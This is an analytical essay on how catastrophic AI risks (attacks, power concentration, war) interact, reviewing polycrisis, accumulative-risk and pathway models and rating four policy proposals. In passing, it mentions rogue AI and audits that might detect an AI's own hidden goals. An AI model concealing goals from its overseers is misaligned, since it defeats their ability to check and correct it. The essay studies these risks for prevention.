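Scoring a measure properly requires a model of how the risks affect one another. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes such a model in words. In a *polycrisis*, several harms interact and do much more damage together than they would separately. Bales suggests that AI could cause a polycrisis severe enough to be an existential catastrophe, but argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate. The 10-point example has a similar structure, since half of its risk comes from interaction.

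According to Bales, one harm can make others worse by using up society's capacity to respond. During the worst of the Covid pandemic, British hospitals had little capacity for anything else. A series of AI-assisted attacks might similarly occupy the officials and journalists who would otherwise notice preparations for a coup. Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what was happening, and wealthy people might be too well protected to care.

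Bales gives no probabilities. We also can't use the model to judge whether interaction raises or lowers risk overall, because Bales deliberately concentrates on interactions that make things worse. Some interactions might reduce risk, such as a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation and so prevents other harms. Bales tentatively suggests putting particular effort into preventing power concentration, since it is central to the routes to catastrophe that the paper describes. Power grabs were also involved in the most risk in the 10-point example, but we invented the chains in that example, and Bales chose which routes to describe.

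*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts sudden catastrophes with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. In the paper's fictional scenario, set in 2035, years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and financial instability have destroyed public trust. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents, markets crash, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A ranking that sorts catastrophes by their final event would put this one under war, but preventing the wars would still leave most of the damage.

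Kasirzadeh's model includes *feedback loops*, in which a harm contributes to further harm that makes the first one worse. To the objection that such a system is too complex to predict, she replies that the complexity makes the model more realistic. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't make the risk easier to calculate. Suppose every unit of harm causes a further *k* units, which cause more harm in the same proportion. If *k* is less than 1, the total harm from one initial unit is 1/(1 − *k*). This is 5 when *k* is 0.8 and 10 when *k* is 0.9, so a small error in *k* can double the estimated total.

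Kasirzadeh proposes simulations that would track how such quantities change together over time, but leaves them to future research. A simulation could show which links matter most under given assumptions. To estimate the actual risk, researchers would also have to measure how strong the links are.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers more concrete models, mapping six risks step by step and identifying places to intervene. In the biological case, someone builds an AI tool for designing organisms, and an attacker uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen. Developers could limit the tool's abilities at the start, and health authorities could prepare to contain an outbreak at the end. Almost any event might trigger a war, so the remedies for that risk are mainly diplomatic.

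These maps show where a measure would act, but not how much it would reduce the risk, because Chin assigns no probabilities or levels of severity. Each map also covers a single scenario for one risk, so it doesn't show how a measure would affect other risks. Chin acknowledges that real risks are more connected and gives the example of an AI race that ends with an authoritarian regime launching a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system.

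Touzet and colleagues argue that a risk model needs both causal scenarios and estimates of likelihood and severity. They find that published scenarios tend to cover a single type of risk, and estimates often neglect how one event changes the chance of another.

One tool they recommend adapting to AI is the *event tree*, which starts with one event and branches according to what happens next. Suppose the chance of a major attack is 10%, the chance that the government then declares an emergency is 50%, and the chance that it then keeps its emergency powers permanently is 20%. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. A law that halved the last figure would reduce the total to 0.5%. Each figure must be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. For the last step, the share of all governments that become dictatorships in an ordinary year would be far too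 low.

A *Bayesian network*, which links each event's probability to its causes, could also include shared causes, such as rapid AI progress. But a standard network can't contain loops, so modellers would have to split the feedback Kasirzadeh describes into separate time periods. Most of the numbers would come from expert judgement, and Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give precise-looking figures too much weight.

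*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that expected losses can be added even if the risks depend on one another, provided that we count each loss once. If we expect 2 million deaths from attacks and 3 million from wars, and put each death under one heading, the total is 5 million. But the 3 million must include deaths in wars that attacks help to cause, so an estimate of war deaths that assumed no attacks would be too low.

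### Would concentrated power make the other risks smaller?

If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. If only one actor had access to dangerous AI, terrorists would find it much harder to get AI help with a bioweapon. 80,000 Hours discusses both points among the main arguments against working on power concentration. But power concentration is itself one of the three catastrophes, so accepting it to prevent the other two makes sense only if it would be much less bad.

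80,000 Hours replies that humanity doesn't have to choose between a benevolent dictatorship and disaster. Regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could also reduce the risks of war and misuse. Some measures may avoid the trade-off. If developers can make AI safe enough to share widely, for example, sharing it would reduce differences in power and help people defend themselves against attacks. The effect of alignment on misuse can also depend on how alignment is designed. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that, in principle, alignment need not make misuse easier.

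80,000 Hours also replies that even if a world with one dominant power would be peaceful, the struggle to dominate it might not be. Competitors would have more to lose, and so more reason to gamble or attack. Suppose the struggle brings a 20% chance of a great power war, and such wars become impossible once it ends, while a world with several powers has a 0.5% chance of one each year. The cumulative risk in the world with several powers would take about 45 years to reach 20%, so over any shorter period, concentrating power would make war more likely overall.

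Trying to prevent power grabs could also cause them. If each faction believes that the others are planning to seize power, each has a reason to act first, much as a declining state may start a preventive war. Publicity might also lead ambitious people to consider seizing power. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests less confrontational language, and notes that "power concentration" sounds milder than "power grabs". It also favors work that is hard to abuse, such as developing audits, over describing in detail how someone might take over. A widely read ranking that put power grabs first could itself encourage more of them.

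A measure may also just move the danger from one group to another. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. A single score for power concentration would have to include both effects.

80,000 Hours concludes that it isn't clear whether power concentration would raise or lower the other risks from AI. It still considers the problem worth working on because it is important and neglected. That is a reasonable way to choose a problem, but someone who doesn't know whether preventing such concentration makes war more or less likely can't say how much a measure against power concentration reduces the total risk.

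### How four proposals affect the three risks

The table gives the most plausible direction of each effect. The sizes are unknown.

| Proposal | Mass-casualty attacks | Power concentration | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Little effect | Lower, if the audits work | Little direct effect |
| Restricted access to dangerous capabilities | Lower | Disputed; depends on who has access | Unclear |
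| A single national AI project | Disputed; fewer places to steal from, but a bigger target | Higher | Disputed; less racing at home, unclear effect abroad |
| Chip export controls | Perhaps slightly lower | Disputed; may be lower in the rival country and higher in the exporting one | Disputed |

Audits for secret loyalties are the easiest to recommend, because they reduce one risk without obviously raising another. They can also help against rogue AI, since an auditor who looks for hidden loyalty to a person may find an AI's own hidden goals. The main doubt is whether they would work, as 80,000 Hours warns that secret loyalties could be hard to detect even with rigorous testing, especially if one company's AI is far more advanced than anything its auditors have.

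Restricting access to dangerous capabilities helps more clearly against attacks than against power concentration, since it stops strangers from getting help with pathogens. Its effect on power depends on who still has access. 80,000 Hours favours sharing the best AI widely when this is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted parties, such as Congress and independent auditors. A developer could then withhold dangerous capabilities from terrorists without being the only one to have them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also holds that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe.

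A single national project is more controversial. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether merging Western efforts would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, if AI progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happens next for the whole world. It might choose to hand power back, but nobody else could force it to.

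The effects on theft are harder to predict. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more resources to protect them, but Forethought notes that it might also provoke larger and earlier attacks. Supporters of a merger can reply that with several projects, thieves need to break into only the weakest. If thieves got a capable model, terrorists might eventually get it too.

A merger would end racing among the Western projects, but *Should there be just one western AGI project*, the forum version, lists the effect on racing with China as unclear in its summary table. The United States might slow down, or it might speed up by pooling its computers, and China might speed up in response. If Chinese leaders saw the merger as a bid for dominance, they would also have a single obvious project to sabotage.

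Chip export controls divide people for similar reasons. Since 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Amodei supports the controls because he fears what an autocratic government could do with powerful AI. They might also slightly reduce the risk of attacks, by slowing the development of capable Chinese models that anyone can download. But a larger American lead could give leading US companies and the US government more power, at home as well as abroad.

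Export controls could make war more or less likely. Controls that make China fall behind faster could strengthen its motive for a preventive war. But a comfortable lead might allow the United States to slow down and negotiate, which could reduce more than one risk. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that unrestrained competition could lead to catastrophic misuse as well as violent conflict. Whether controls ease or intensify competition depends on what the United States does with its lead and whether China's leaders believe its promises.
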